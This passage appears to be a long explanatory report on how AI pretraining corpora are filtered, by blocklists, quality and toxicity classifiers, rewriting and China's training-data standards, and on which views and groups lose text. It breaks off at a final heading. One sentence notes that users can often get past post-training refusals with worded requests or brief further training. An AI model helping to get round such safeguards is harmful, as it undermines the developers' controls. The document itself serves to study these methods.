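# Filtering AI Training Data by Worldview: What Is Left Out and Who Decides

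## How training text is chosen, and what makes a filter worldview-driven

A large language model is a computer program that produces text, and what it can produce depends mostly on the text its developers trained it on. Training starts with a pretraining corpus, a large body of text from which the model first learns by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. The corpus can contain trillions of words, mostly from web pages that people select using rules. Most of these rules target spam, duplicates and gibberish, but a rule can also target ideas. Worldview-driven filtering means leaving text out of a corpus because of the religious, political or ideological view it expresses, or because the people selecting the text judge it false based on their own worldview.

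China regulates what developers may train on, Elon Musk's company xAI has announced a plan to rewrite its training corpus, and small teams have built models for religious believers. People disagree about whether narrower text makes a model less accurate, whether outsiders can tell what is missing, and who may legitimately choose. These questions are hard to judge without knowing how developers build an ordinary corpus, because they use the same tools to filter text by worldview.

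### From web crawl to corpus

Most training text comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that automated programs have collected over many years. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, gives figures for every stage from that archive to the finished corpus. The team began with 252.6 billion documents. It removed pages from listed spam and adult sites, then pages that were too short or too long, pages full of symbols or repeated phrases, and pages in languages other than English. That left 38.8 billion documents, about 15 percent.

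The team then removed duplicates, because a model gains little from training on the same text more than a handful of times. Exact copies made up 67 percent of the remaining pool. After the team also removed near-copies and repeated boilerplate, 9.7 billion documents were left. An article that a thousand sites reprint word for word therefore counts about once at this stage.

In the last stage, weighting, developers decide how much of each kind of text to use. The Olmo team sorted its web pages into 24 topics, including "Politics", and split each topic into 20 tiers by quality score. It then trained many very small models on different mixtures, tested them, and used the results to search for the mixture predicted to score best. The final corpus held 5.93 trillion tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). Web pages supplied 76 percent of it, scientific PDFs 14 percent, computer code 7 percent,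 and Wikipedia and its sister site Wikibooks together 0.04 percent. Only about a third of the web pages that had passed every earlier stage were used. Weighting can therefore exclude as much text as a filter does, even without a rule specifying what to exclude.

The share of text removed at each step differs between projects. In *CuraWeb* (2026), removing exact copies cut 184.9 billion raw documents to 41.4 billion, and a list of banned addresses then took out only another 5.5 percent. Many developers skip most of this work by starting from a corpus that others have cleaned. *OPEN-1B* (2026) describes a model whose builders combined four public sources and relied on the filters already applied to them. They also added a few of their own. From one source, for example, they kept only pages with an educational score of at least 3, which was about a quarter of it. One team's judgement about what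 is worth including can therefore affect models that other people build years later.

### Four ways to leave a view out

*What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2026) reviews 55 technical reports on language models and sorts the methods for keeping harmful text out of training into eight groups. Several of these methods, namely word lists, lists of sources, and classifiers, can also be used to keep out a particular view. Another option is to rewrite the documents.

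A blocklist is a list of words or web addresses whose presence removes a document. Checking for words takes so little computation that it can be done on billions of pages. It works best on things with fixed names, such as a person, a massacre or a banned organisation. It misses paraphrases, misspellings and new slang, and it cannot distinguish an advocate from a critic, since both use the same words. It also cannot separate different senses of a word, such as "virus" in medicine and in computer security. Builders who are very worried about missing something make the list long and accept that it will also remove documents they would have kept. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) used a deliberately broad list to remove discussion of AI from a corpus, and the list flagged 9.30 percent of the pretraining data.

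Assessing flagged documents in context can correct some of this. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to remove biology text that might help someone make a weapon. Their word list flagged any document with two or more listed terms. The list alone would have removed 9.36 percent of the documents in the later part of training. A second program then assessed each flagged document as a whole and restored nearly half of them, which lowered the figure to 4.96 percent. Standard web corpora filtered with word lists have mostly not had this second check.

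Source lists select text by its publisher rather than its content. Banning an outlet removes everything on its site, including weather reports, but doesn't remove its articles where other sites reprint or quote them. A list of approved sources is much stricter because it excludes any source nobody thought to add. Stranisci and Hardmeier give the example of BERT, an early language model trained on Wikipedia and a collection of books. They also describe a corpus of pages that users of the forum Reddit had linked to and upvoted at least three times. A list of approved sources also leaves no record of what it excluded, which makes it hard to criticise.

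A filter classifier is a small model that scores each document for an unwanted property, and developers remove the documents that score above a chosen threshold. (Quality classifiers score for a wanted property, so developers keep the high-scoring documents.) A team has people or a large language model label a sample of pages, trains the small model to imitate the labels, and runs it over the whole corpus. A classifier can respond to tone and argument as well as vocabulary. For this reason, Ball and Hackemann (2026) argue in *Position* that keyword and address filters suit the removal of particular facts or events, while classifiers can remove whole viewpoints.

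A classifier learns whatever separates its labelled examples, whether or not anyone intended it. In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) tested three classifiers that score pages for educational value. They had a language model rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia, with instructions to keep the information the same. The rewriting moved between 5 and 7 percent of documents from rejection to acceptance, depending on the classifier. If a classifier meant to filter out an unwelcome view has a similar bias, it may remove forum-style posts that express the view but let through encyclopedic text that does the same.

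Rewriting keeps a document but changes what it conveys. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) used a language model to reword harmful text so that it explains the risks instead of spreading the content, and produced over 100 billion tokens this way. This preserves subject matter that deletion would lose, but rewriting can also introduce errors. *Recycling the Web* (2025) reports that its rewriting mostly kept the meaning of the originals but sometimes changed it significantly, especially when a page was short or listed unrelated things. *RePro* (2025) shows a page of five facts about the Gallipoli campaign to which other rewriting methods added loosely related material, such as the assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand. That addition is harmless, but a rewriter can also put claims into a corpus that no source made, and counting deleted documents would not reveal them.

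All of these methods are subject to leakage, in which excluded content still reaches the model through missed documents or hints in the remaining text. Even a small amount can be enough for a model to learn from. Rathi and Radford (2026) note in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, picked up basic French from stray French phrases in English pages.

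### What a threshold costs

Suppose a corpus has 1,000,000 documents, and 1 percent of them, 10,000, express a view that the selector wants to remove. A classifier catches 90 percent of those and wrongly flags 2 percent of the other 990,000. It removes 9,000 unwanted documents and 19,800 others, so about 69 percent of what it removes is text the filter was not meant to remove. This loss is called collateral removal. The classifier also misses 1,000 unwanted documents, which stay in the corpus.

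If the selector raises the threshold, the filter removes only the most blatant documents. Lowering it also removes the subtle ones, along with many that merely resemble them. The middle row below shows the case just described, and the other two rows use invented but plausible error rates for the same classifier.

| Threshold | Share of unwanted caught | Share of innocent flagged | Unwanted removed | Innocent removed | Collateral share of removals | Unwanted left |
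|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 60% | 0.2% | 6,000 | 1,980 | 25% | 4,000 |
| Middle | 90% | 2% | 9,000 | 19,800 | 69% | 1,000 |
| Low | 99% | 10% | 9,900 | 99,000 | 91% | 100 |

No setting gives both a clean corpus and a small loss. The rarity of the view matters as much as the accuracy of the classifier, because thoroughly removing a fringe opinion discards far more other text, per unwanted document caught, than removing a common one. If 10 percent of the documents were unwanted, the middle setting would remove 90,000 of them and 18,000 others, and the collateral share would drop to 17 percent. If only 0.1 percent were unwanted, it would climb to 96 percent.

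*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) describes a real classifier with the same tradeoff, built to find medical pages in a corpus of educational web text. At a high threshold, 94 percent of the pages it selected were medical, but it found only 51 percent of the medical pages. At the setting that best balanced the two kinds of error, 15 percent of the medical pages would have stayed in the corpus. At a low threshold, it caught 99 percent of them, but more than half of what it removed was not medical. Glarou and Jaggi used the low threshold for their filter because a model can learn a lot about a subject from even a few missed documents. A selector who regards a view as dangerous has the same reason to set the threshold low. The filter would then be most likely to also remove text that resembles the view, such as histories of the movement, scholarship on it, and rebuttals.

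### Four reasons and one blog post

Developers filter for quality to get well-formed, informative text. They filter for legal reasons when a page infringes copyright or exposes someone's private details. The Olmo team, for instance, dropped 4.9 percent of its scientific PDFs when screening for sensitive personal data. Developers also filter for safety when text could help someone do harm. Worldview is a fourth reason, and in principle the four are easy to tell apart.

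Different filters can remove the same document for different reasons. Suppose a mother who believes that the measles vaccine made her son ill writes a blog post urging other parents to refuse it. The post is badly spelled and surrounded by advertisements, and it includes half a newspaper article and the name of the boy's doctor. A quality filter could remove it for its spelling, a legal filter for the article or the doctor's name, a safety filter because parents might follow the advice, and a worldview filter because she rejects mainstream medicine. Whichever filter removes the post, the corpus ends up the same. Some pipelines make several of these judgements about each document. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) describes scoring every document on factual accuracy, grammar and safety, among other measures.

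One way to find out why the filter removed the post is to run it again on a version in which the mother urges parents to vaccinate, leaving the bad spelling, advertisements, pasted article and doctor's name unchanged. If the filter keeps that version, it removed the original because of her opinion. This test does not distinguish a worldview filter from a safety filter, which would also treat the two versions differently, based on the belief that refusing the vaccine harms children. The evidence for that belief is very strong, and removing the post may well be wise, but the post would still be removed for what it asserts. Safety and worldview overlap whenever a text is judged harmful because it is judged false.

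Filtering for quality also favours some subjects over others. *Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025) examined two widely used quality filters and found that both raised the share of politics, health, science and history in a corpus, although this was not an explicit goal. It also found that the topics that would most improve results were science, history and health on one popular test, and home, hobbies and fashion on another. What counts as good data therefore depends on the test a developer wants to do well on. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) reports that its educational classifier cut back business, entertainment and travel. Classifiers also differ in what they favour. *Nemotron-CC* (2024) compared the thousand websites that each of two classifiers favoured most and found only 368 on both lists. These results show that a quality score already contains a view of what is worth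 learning, so someone choosing data could hide stronger opinions in it. They concern subject matter, and do not show that the filters prefer one political side.

### Absent knowledge and withheld knowledge

Missing training text is only one possible reason a chatbot will not discuss an event. Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text but does not yet behave as an assistant. Post-training then shapes how the model answers, including what it refuses. A model that refuses because of post-training still contains the information. Rathi and Radford note that users can often get around such refusals with carefully worded requests or a little further training.

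A system prompt is a set of instructions, usually hidden from the user, that the provider places before each conversation and can change in minutes. Retrieval fetches documents when the user asks a question and gives them to the model to supplement what it learned in training. Ball and Hackemann compare the methods of control by depth. They rate the effect of pretraining filters as fundamental, post-training as persistent, and controls at the time of use as superficial. Cost falls in the same order, and only a well-funded developer can filter a corpus and train a large model on it from scratch.

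Filtering before training leaves the model without the removed content, so it may answer questions about that content wrongly rather than refuse. Rathi and Radford trained models on a corpus without medical text and then asked them health questions; one replied that bone cysts are a type of bacteria. Users can tell from a refusal that something is being held back, but not from a confident wrong answer. Calibration, or how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right, therefore matters in judging a filtered model.

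Material left out of training data can be added back later. The filtered models that O'Brien and colleagues trained had not learned the excluded biology, but they could use it when someone supplied it with the question, as a search tool would. Developers can also do this through continued pretraining, which is further next-word training of an existing model on chosen text. A group with a worldview and a small budget can use the same technique to train a model on its own literature. This adds a view without deleting the others, and much of what the model learned from its original corpus may remain.

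Several mechanisms can make a chatbot silent on a topic, and one conversation rarely shows which is at work. The clearest evidence comes from matched models, which developers train alike except for the text under study, so they can attribute any difference to that text. O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered and unfiltered models the same design and the same amount of training, 550 billion tokens, and replaced the documents they filtered out with others.

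## Blocklists and toxicity filters in standard web corpora

Developers routinely filter obscenity and abuse out of web corpora, and they seldom mean to remove opinions. But someone must decide which words are obscene and which sentences are abusive, and people with different moral views decide differently. The best-documented example is C4, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, which Google researchers made from the April 2019 Common Crawl snapshot and used to train the language model T5.

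### A word list made for a search box

*Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019), which introduced C4, lists the cleaning rules. The team discarded pages with fewer than five sentences. It also discarded any page with a curly bracket, because these are common in code and rare in prose, and any page with a word on a public list of "dirty, naughty, obscene or otherwise bad words".

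The list came from Shutterstock, a stock photo company. According to Shutterstock's *Our List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, and Otherwise Bad Words* (2012), the company used it to keep certain words out of its search suggestions and recommendations. The page names no individual authors, and Shutterstock invites anyone to add words. The list has versions in more than two dozen languages, including Klingon. Shutterstock calls the contents subjective and says its compilers asked, "What wouldn't we want to suggest that people look at?" The company says the answer varies between cultures, so it made its best guess.

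Wrongly blocking a word does little harm in a search box, because a customer can still type "sex" even if the site does not suggest it. The same mistake in filtering a corpus removes a whole page.

Developers have borrowed other lists in the same way. *Towards a Cleaner Document-Oriented Multilingual Crawled Corpus* (2022) describes a web corpus whose adult-content filter starts from about 3.7 million addresses, taken from a collection of blocklists that schools usually use to control internet access. Shutterstock has since stopped maintaining its own list, according to *LDNOOBW V2*, a successor that merges that list with others and contains over 50,000 words in 75 languages.

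### What the list removed from C4

Google published the scripts for making C4, but running them costs thousands of dollars. Dodge, Sap and colleagues rebuilt the corpus for *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) and released it both with and without the word-list filter. The filter removed about 8 percent of the documents (from 395 million to 365 million) but 21 percent of the tokens (from 198 billion to 156 billion).

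The gap arises because the removed documents were longer, averaging about 1,400 tokens against about 430 for those that stayed. A rule that acts on a single word removes long texts more often because they have more chances to contain one. If listed words appeared at random, on average once every 10,000 tokens, the rule would remove about 4 percent of 400-token pages and 39 percent of 5,000-token pages. In practice, listed words cluster in certain kinds of text, but long articles and reports are still more likely to be removed than short posts.

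Dodge and colleagues then sorted a random sample of 100,000 removed documents into 50 groups by vocabulary. Sixteen groups, containing 31 percent of the documents, were largely sexual. Some of the others consisted of hate speech, which the list was also meant to catch, but others were about medicine, law, politics, religion and infant care.

Words for sexual orientation, such as "lesbian" and "gay", were more strongly associated with removal than words for race or ethnicity. The team read a sample of 50 removed documents containing those two words. Of these, 22 percent of the documents mentioning "lesbian" and 36 percent of those mentioning "gay" were neither sexual nor offensive, so most of the removals were what the filter's designers intended. The rest included pages on same-sex relationships and marriage, a subject on which people disagree for moral and religious reasons.

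Essays for and against same-sex marriage are both likely to use the listed words, so the list does not favor either side and is not a worldview-driven filter in the sense given earlier. It does reflect a judgment about which words are unfit to read, and applying that judgment reduces the amount of text on whole subjects.

Removal rates differed most by dialect. A statistical model assigned each document to the variety of English it most resembled. The blocklist removed 42 percent of the documents classed as African American English and 32 percent of those classed as Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2 percent of those classed as White-aligned English. These rates call for some caution because the dialect model was trained on tweets, which differ from web pages. The list also includes a reclaimed slur that is common in African American speech, so that word could cause a page to be both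 classed as African American English and removed.

The word list also explains only a small part of how rare these dialects are in C4. African American English made up 0.07 percent of the finished corpus and, judging from the removal rates, only about 0.11 percent before the word list was applied. Most of the shortage must have come from the crawl or from earlier rules. One of those rules kept only pages that a language detector rated at least 99 percent likely to be English, and such detectors may be less sure about nonstandard spelling and grammar.

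The filter affected T5's vocabulary, the set of word pieces the model reads and writes, because the team built it from already filtered text. The vocabulary has no entry for "sex", so T5 has to assemble the word from the pieces "s" and "ex".

### Whose writing counts as quality

Quality classifiers also score some people's writing above others', even though they contain no list of bad words. OpenAI trained the classifier for GPT-3, its 2020 language model, to distinguish three kinds of reference text (Wikipedia, books, and pages that Reddit users had linked to) from random web pages, then used it to favour pages that resembled the reference text. Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, rebuilt this classifier from OpenAI's description and ran it on 910,000 articles from the newspapers of 1,410 American high schools. School newspapers were useful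 because each can be matched to census data on its neighbourhood.

Articles from larger schools, and from richer, more educated and more urban areas, scored higher, though each effect was modest. Scores represent the classifier's estimated probability, from 0 to 100 percent, that an article is high quality. Articles from areas where the share of adults with college degrees was 17 percentage points higher scored about 1 point higher. Doubling local home values had about the same effect. Together, the measured factors accounted for only 14 percent of the variation between schools. Schools in Democratic-leaning counties also scored higher, but that correlation is not adjusted for education or city living, both of which are linked to politics in the United States.

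Subject and style mattered much more. Among opinion pieces, an article entirely about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than one about food, other things being equal. Articles that used "I" or "you" scored about 5 points lower. Such a filter would favour a student's election column over the same student's account of a family meal.

The classifier did not favour accurate text. Gururangan and colleagues scored about 9,900 articles from news outlets that fact-checkers rate as reliable and 7,700 from outlets they rate as unreliable, and found no significant difference between the two groups' scores. The classifier scores text by its words and short phrases, and an unreliable outlet can easily imitate the vocabulary of professional news. A developer who wants to remove falsehoods needs a different tool and has to decide what is false.

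### Which people disappear with the removed text

Since C4 was created in 2019, developers have added classifiers that score text for toxicity (abuse, hatred or obscenity). Stranisci and Hardmeier, who surveyed filtering methods, also tested seven filters on web pages from August 2024. They took five samples of about 103,000 documents, found the named people in them, and looked up each person's gender and origin in Wikidata, a public database. They counted how many mentions of these people each filter would remove if applied sentence by sentence.

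The Shutterstock list removed 4.2 percent of the mentions of Western women and 2.3 percent of those of Western men. For people from formerly colonised countries or minorities, it removed 3.0 percent for women and 1.6 percent for men. The three toxicity classifiers each removed less than 1 percent of any group, but in nearly every case they removed more women than men. Part of the gap between the sexes comes from pornography, so a filter that works as intended will still remove more women than men. Among Western women, the occupation that the filters removed most often was "pornographic actor", which is not among the most common occupations of the women in the full sample.

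The filters also differed in what they flagged as harmful. One toxicity classifier flagged only 36 percent of the sentences that another had flagged. A second word list, Hatebase, is meant to catch slurs, but its five most frequent matches included "married to" and "of white". Quality classifiers could not replace either kind of filter. One trained to select text like Wikipedia kept 85 percent of all sentences and at least 90 percent of those that the other filters had flagged as harmful.

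### The 2026 audit

The most detailed test of current filters appears in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, June 2026), which ran four pretraining filters on Common Crawl sentences: the Shutterstock list used for C4, Hatebase, a classifier from the Dolma corpus, and HateBERT, a classifier trained on posts from banned Reddit communities. It also tested three guardrails, which are models that check a chatbot's inputs and outputs during use and block what they class as unsafe. Llama-Guard comes from Meta, Qwen3Guard from the Chinese company Alibaba, and MD-Judge from a group that built a safety benchmark. The table gives the percentage of sentences flagged, grouped by whom they mention.

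| System | Cisgender | Transgender | Men | Women | Central Americans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 word list | 48.5 | 76.8 | 47.3 | 61.4 | 99.3 |
| Hatebase | 5.7 | 3.5 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 0.2 |
| Dolma classifier | 23.0 | 20.5 | 23.5 | 25.5 | 8.1 |
| HateBERT | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Llama-Guard | 21.5 | 38.1 | 19.4 | 30.1 | 95.9 |
| MD-Judge | 33.0 | 48.1 | 31.3 | 43.3 | 65.9 |
| Qwen3Guard | 43.6 | 68.3 | 42.1 | 56.5 | 98.7 |

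Stranisci and colleagues conclude that all the filters and guardrails flag marginalised groups too often, but their figures support this only for the three guardrails and one of the four filters, the C4 word list. Of the other filters, Hatebase and the Dolma classifier flagged transgender mentions slightly less often than cisgender ones, and HateBERT flagged almost nothing.

The audit describes its pool for these rates as sentences that at least one of the four filters had already flagged, so the 76.8 percent is a share of those sentences, not of everything the web contains about transgender people. These rates therefore cannot show which group loses more text overall. Suppose the web sample held 10,000 sentences about each group, and the filters together flagged 800 of the sentences about cisgender people and 400 of those about transgender people. At the published rates, the word list would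 have flagged more sentences about cisgender people (388) than about transgender people (307).

The published numbers do not fully match that description either. If at least one filter had flagged every sentence in the pool, the four filters' rates would add up to 100 percent or more, since some sentences are flagged twice. For cisgender mentions they add up to 77 percent, so either the pool included some unflagged sentences or the figures contain an error. The pool was clearly far from a normal sample of the web, because the same word list removed only 2 to 4 percent of the mentions of named people in the earlier benchmark, which used the same crawl.

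Pornography may also explain part of the transgender gap, because pornographic sites use words for transgender people as category names. The audit does not separate pornographic pages from others, so it cannot show how much of the gap comes from ordinary writing about transgender people.

### Few sentences or repeated ones

The result for Central America, which in the United Nations scheme includes Mexico, is so extreme that it needs checking. The audit does not say how many sentences it rests on, but the table implies more than 400, so the result does not come from just a handful. Hatebase flagged 0.2 percent of the sentences, and with 400 or fewer, even one flagged sentence would round to more than 0.2 percent.

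The figure for Central Americans may still come from a handful of pages. The audit does not report removing duplicates, which are common in web text. Three systems flagged nearly every sentence while the Dolma classifier flagged only 8 percent, as one would expect if the sentences were much alike. MD-Judge flagged Central American mentions about 25 points more often than those of other regions. With over 400 independent sentences, a gap that size would be significant at a much stricter level than the 5 percent the audit reports, which suggests that the sentences were not independent. A block of text repeated across an escort or pornography site could produce this pattern. Until someone publishes the sentences with duplicates removed, the figure is weak evidence of how filters treat Central Americans.

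### Agreement among machines and people

The audit compared the systems using Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard agreed fairly well, with a kappa of 0.60, and Llama-Guard's kappa with each of them was only about half that. The C4 word list, which came from a photo company, reached about 0.50 with both MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard, so it would also catch much of the text that these large models class as unsafe. The other three filters agreed only weakly with any guardrail.

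The guardrails also flagged a small share of the sentences that no filter had flagged, and for different reasons. Most of Llama-Guard's flags were for intellectual property and privacy. Nearly a quarter of Qwen3Guard's were for "politically sensitive" content, a category that none of the four filters covers.

Two annotators then judged 500 of the sentences. They would have kept 88.5 percent of what the filters flagged and 91.3 percent of what the guardrails flagged. For example, they would have kept a sentence describing how doctors scrape a wart to examine it, which the Dolma classifier had flagged. All three guardrails, but none of the filters, flagged a sentence accusing the Democratic Party of using asylum to bring in voters. An annotator wanted to keep it to preserve a political point of view. The annotators gave protecting a political viewpoint as the reason for keeping 54 sentences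 and political slant as a reason for removing 17.

Two features of this test probably raised the 88.5 percent figure. The team chose many sentences on which the systems disagreed, so the clearest cases of abuse and pornography were underrepresented. The annotators also judged sentences in isolation, and many sentences on a pornographic page look harmless alone, so someone who would keep each of them might still remove the page. For a rule like C4's, which deletes a whole page for one word, sentence-level judgements can also understate how much harmless text is lost, because they do not count the harmless text deleted along with the flagged sentence.

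Both annotators were linguistics students interning on the project. They agreed on 85 percent of the sentences, but mostly on which to keep, and their kappa was 0.46. If both wanted to remove sentences equally often, these figures imply that each would have removed about one in six, and that they agreed on fewer than half of the sentences that either wanted to remove. Their reasons also varied. An advertisement for call girls in Hyderabad was marked for keeping on the grounds that removing it would make sex workers less visible, while the team's records show similar advertisements marked for removal because they objectify sex workers. The audit shows convincingly that filters flag a good deal of text that reasonable people would keep, but it does not establish that such text makes up nearly nine-tenths of everything filtered.

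### The case for these filters

Dodge and colleagues recommend that developers stop using word lists to filter web text. Developers have reasons to keep them, including that they take little computation to run. Having a large model recheck the flagged pages, as in the biology filter described earlier, would restore some of the harmless pages, but it takes more computation and was not practical when Google built C4.

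Common Crawl does contain the kind of material that the filters target. *What's in the Box?* (Luccioni and Viviano, 2021) found both hate speech and pornography in it. A company that offers a chatbot to schools and offices has an interest in limiting how much of this the model learns to reproduce, although removing it also makes the model worse at recognising such material. The C4 list left 92 percent of the documents in place, and nearly a third of what it removed was sexual. A developer in 2019 could reasonably have accepted that result from a list that was free and took no work to apply.

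Some selection is unavoidable because nobody can train on everything ever written. Gururangan and colleagues, who are critical of quality filters, accept this and ask developers to state their criteria and reasons. Google published the rule for C4, so anyone can read the list, object to a particular word and run the filter again without it. Critics know so much about the filter's faults largely because of this. By the standard Gururangan and colleagues set, the C4 list compares well with much of what came later. In the survey by Stranisci and Hardmeier, the reports on ten models or model families, including GPT-4, Claude, Grok-2 and DeepSeek-V3, did not mention any method for filtering harmful text out of the training data.

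## China's rules on what models may be trained on

Developers chose the filters described so far, but in China the government lists what developers should leave out and limits how much of that material a source of text may contain. The list begins with content that violates the "core socialist values", twelve official values that include patriotism, harmony and the rule of law. It also covers pornography, discrimination and trade secrets, among other things.

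### From a clause about values to a procedure

China's basic rules for chatbots are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, issued them with six other agencies in July 2023. According to Ball and Hackemann, they require AI-generated content to align with the core socialist values and forbid output that harms the nation's image. They also require a security assessment for services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people but left the process and criteria unclear, according to Geopolitechs' *China further clarifies security requirement for GAI service providers*.

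TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, published a technical document called *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (TC260-003, 2024). The October 2023 draft already included a list of 31 risks and a ban on any single source with more than 5 percent illegal or inappropriate content, both of which later standards kept. The document had no legal force, but Geopolitechs expected companies to follow it because it was the only official text with detailed criteria for the assessments.

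Two national standards came next, both issued on 25 April 2025 and in force since 1 November 2025. GB/T 45654 covers the whole service, from training data to user complaints, and GB/T 45652 covers training data in more detail. A catalogue entry, *GB/T 45652-2025* (2025), lists the second as "recommended", which is what the "T" stands for. But the introduction to GB/T 45654 links that standard to the filing and testing of services that can influence public opinion, so a company launching a public chatbot has a strong reason to comply.

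English-language accounts of GB/T 45654 are more reliable than those of GB/T 45652. In May 2026, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, translated the final GB/T 45654, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025). For GB/T 45652, CSET translated only the March 2024 draft, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2024), and noted that it had not seen a public copy of the final version. The final Chinese text, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *网络安全技术 生成式人工智能预训练和优化训练数据安全规范* (2025), differs a good deal from that draft. It adds the 5 percent limit and drops the appendix on the size of keyword lists. Digital Policy Alert's *China*, an online entry on the adopted standard, still mentions a list of at least 10,000 keywords, which appears in the draft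 but not in the final text.

### The checks, step by step

The table follows the final text of both standards. "Bad" stands for what they call illegal and unhealthy information.

| Step | What the developer does | Limit | Where the rule appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before collection | Samples each source at random | No more than 5% bad | Main text of both |
| After collection | Samples the data from each source again | No more than 5% bad | Main text of both |
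| Before training | Filters all the data and removes what is bad | None given | Main text of both |
| Human check | Reads at least 4,000 random items | At least 96% clean | Main text of GB/T 45652, reference appendix of GB/T 45654 |
| Automated check | Scans at least 10% of the data | At least 98% clean | Main text of GB/T 45652, reference appendix of GB/T 45654 |

For filtering, the standards list keywords, classifiers and spot checks by people. The reference appendix of GB/T 45654 recommends a library of at least 10,000 keywords, updated at least weekly. The library should contain at least 200 keywords for each of eight risks under core socialist values and at least 100 for each of nine kinds of discrimination. Those minimums total 2,500, so developers choose how to distribute the other 7,500. The weekly updates probably matter more for screening a chatbot's conversations than for filtering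 training data, because adding a keyword after training cannot remove anything the model has already learned.

The final text of GB/T 45652 doesn't specify sizes for keyword libraries, but it calls for separate libraries and classifiers for each language. For text, it also calls for a library of ambiguous terms, which could reduce mistaken removals. Developers must record where each document came from, including the web address, and what they filtered. The information that GB/T 45654 calls for companies to publish includes a summary of the model and algorithms, but no account of what they left out of the training data. A regulator could therefore learn much more about a Chinese corpus than the public can.

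Both standards also require a developer that uses foreign data to combine it with a "reasonable" share of domestic data, and GB/T 45652 applies this to each batch of training. Neither standard gives a ratio. CSET's translators note that the Chinese word for "foreign" here also covers Hong Kong, Macao and Taiwan. The rule leaves foreign views in the corpus but ensures that the model also learns from text published under mainland China's content laws.

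### Five percent of each source

The final text of GB/T 45654 applies the 5 percent limit to each source, and defines a source as a domain name, a data provider, an open-source dataset or something similar. The Chinese original, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *网络安全技术 生成式人工智能服务安全基本要求* (2025), has the same wording. The May 2024 draft, archived as AGORA's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), already applied the limit to each source. The limit is often misread as applying to the whole training set. The website of Tech Jacks Solutions, for example, calls it the "Maximum Training Data Contamination".

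GB/T 45652 may have added to the confusion. One clause in its final text limits bad information in "data" to 5 percent without mentioning sources. But a later clause forbids training on data from a source that exceeds the limit, and the evaluation method also checks each source separately.

What stays in a corpus can depend on whether the limit applies to each source or to the whole corpus. Suppose a developer collects 900,000 documents from an encyclopedia site, of which 1 percent are bad, and 100,000 from a forum, of which 20 percent are bad. Together they contain 29,000 bad documents, or 2.9 percent. A limit on the whole corpus would allow all of them. The actual rule excludes the forum, including its 80,000 good documents. It can therefore remove a whole website because of a small share of its pages, whereas C4's word list could remove a single page because of one word.

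Developers must still filter the data from sources that meet the 5 percent limit on bad material. The filtered data must then be at least 96 percent clean when people check it and 98 percent clean when software does.

The definition of a source leaves a way around the limit. If someone had already published the same million documents as one open dataset, the developer could count them as a single source with 2.9 percent bad content, and the forum would pass. Another clause in the final GB/T 45652 encourages such grouping by requiring each source to supply at least 1 percent of the data of its type. All text in one language counts as one type, so the clause, taken literally, allows no more than 100 sources of Chinese text. Because a web crawl draws on millions of sites, developers can comply only by grouping sites into larger sources, which weakens the check on each site.

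### What a small sample can show

Neither standard specifies how many documents to sample from a source. If a developer reads 200 random documents from a website and finds 8 bad ones, or 4 percent, the site appears to pass. But the 95 percent confidence interval, a range of true shares that fit the result reasonably well, runs from roughly 2 to 8 percent, so the site could still be over the limit.

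A 200-document check would often give the wrong result. A site where 7 percent of documents are bad would pass about one time in six, and a site where 4 percent are bad would fail about as often. It would take about 1,800 documents to show with reasonable confidence that a site at 4 percent is under the limit. Neither standard forbids a developer from drawing a new sample after a failure, and with five independent tries, the site at 7 percent would have about a 60 percent chance of passing at least once.

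The human check on the filtered data is much more precise, with a margin of error of only about 0.6 percentage points if 4 percent of 4,000 items are bad. The automated check covers far more text but may reveal less, because the standards let developers run it with the same keywords and classifiers they used for filtering, which would miss the same material again.

### What counts as illegal and unhealthy

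The risk list is an appendix to GB/T 45654. The draft of GB/T 45652 included most of the list, but the final version refers to GB/T 45654 instead. Of the 31 risks, 29 count towards the limits on training data. The other two concern inaccurate or unhelpful answers in services such as medical advice.

The first group has eight risks, under the heading of content that violates core socialist values:

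- inciting people to subvert state power or overthrow the socialist system
- endangering national security and interests, or harming the national image
- inciting separatism, or undermining national unity and social stability
- promoting terrorism or extremism
- promoting ethnic hatred
- promoting violence, obscenity or pornography
- spreading false and harmful information
- anything else that laws and regulations prohibit

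The other 21 are nine kinds of discrimination, five commercial violations such as copyright infringement, and seven violations of other people's rights, such as privacy.

"Harming the national image" concerns worldview, while many of the other risks have little to do with it. If two articles reported the same death toll from a flood, a filter for this risk could remove the one that blamed officials and keep the one that praised the rescue. Such a filter fits the definition of worldview-driven filtering. The standard gives no examples of what harms the national image, so developers have to guess what regulators would object to. Since a company risks more by keeping too much than by removing too much, it has a reason to filter broadly.

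However, the standard does not ask developers to remove politics as a subject. Its reference appendix describes two sets of at least 500 test questions each. The model should refuse at least 95 percent of the first set and no more than 5 percent of the second, which covers China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs", among other subjects. A model trained on no political text would struggle to answer the second set well, so developers have a reason to add approved political text as well as remove the rest.

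### How companies are said to comply

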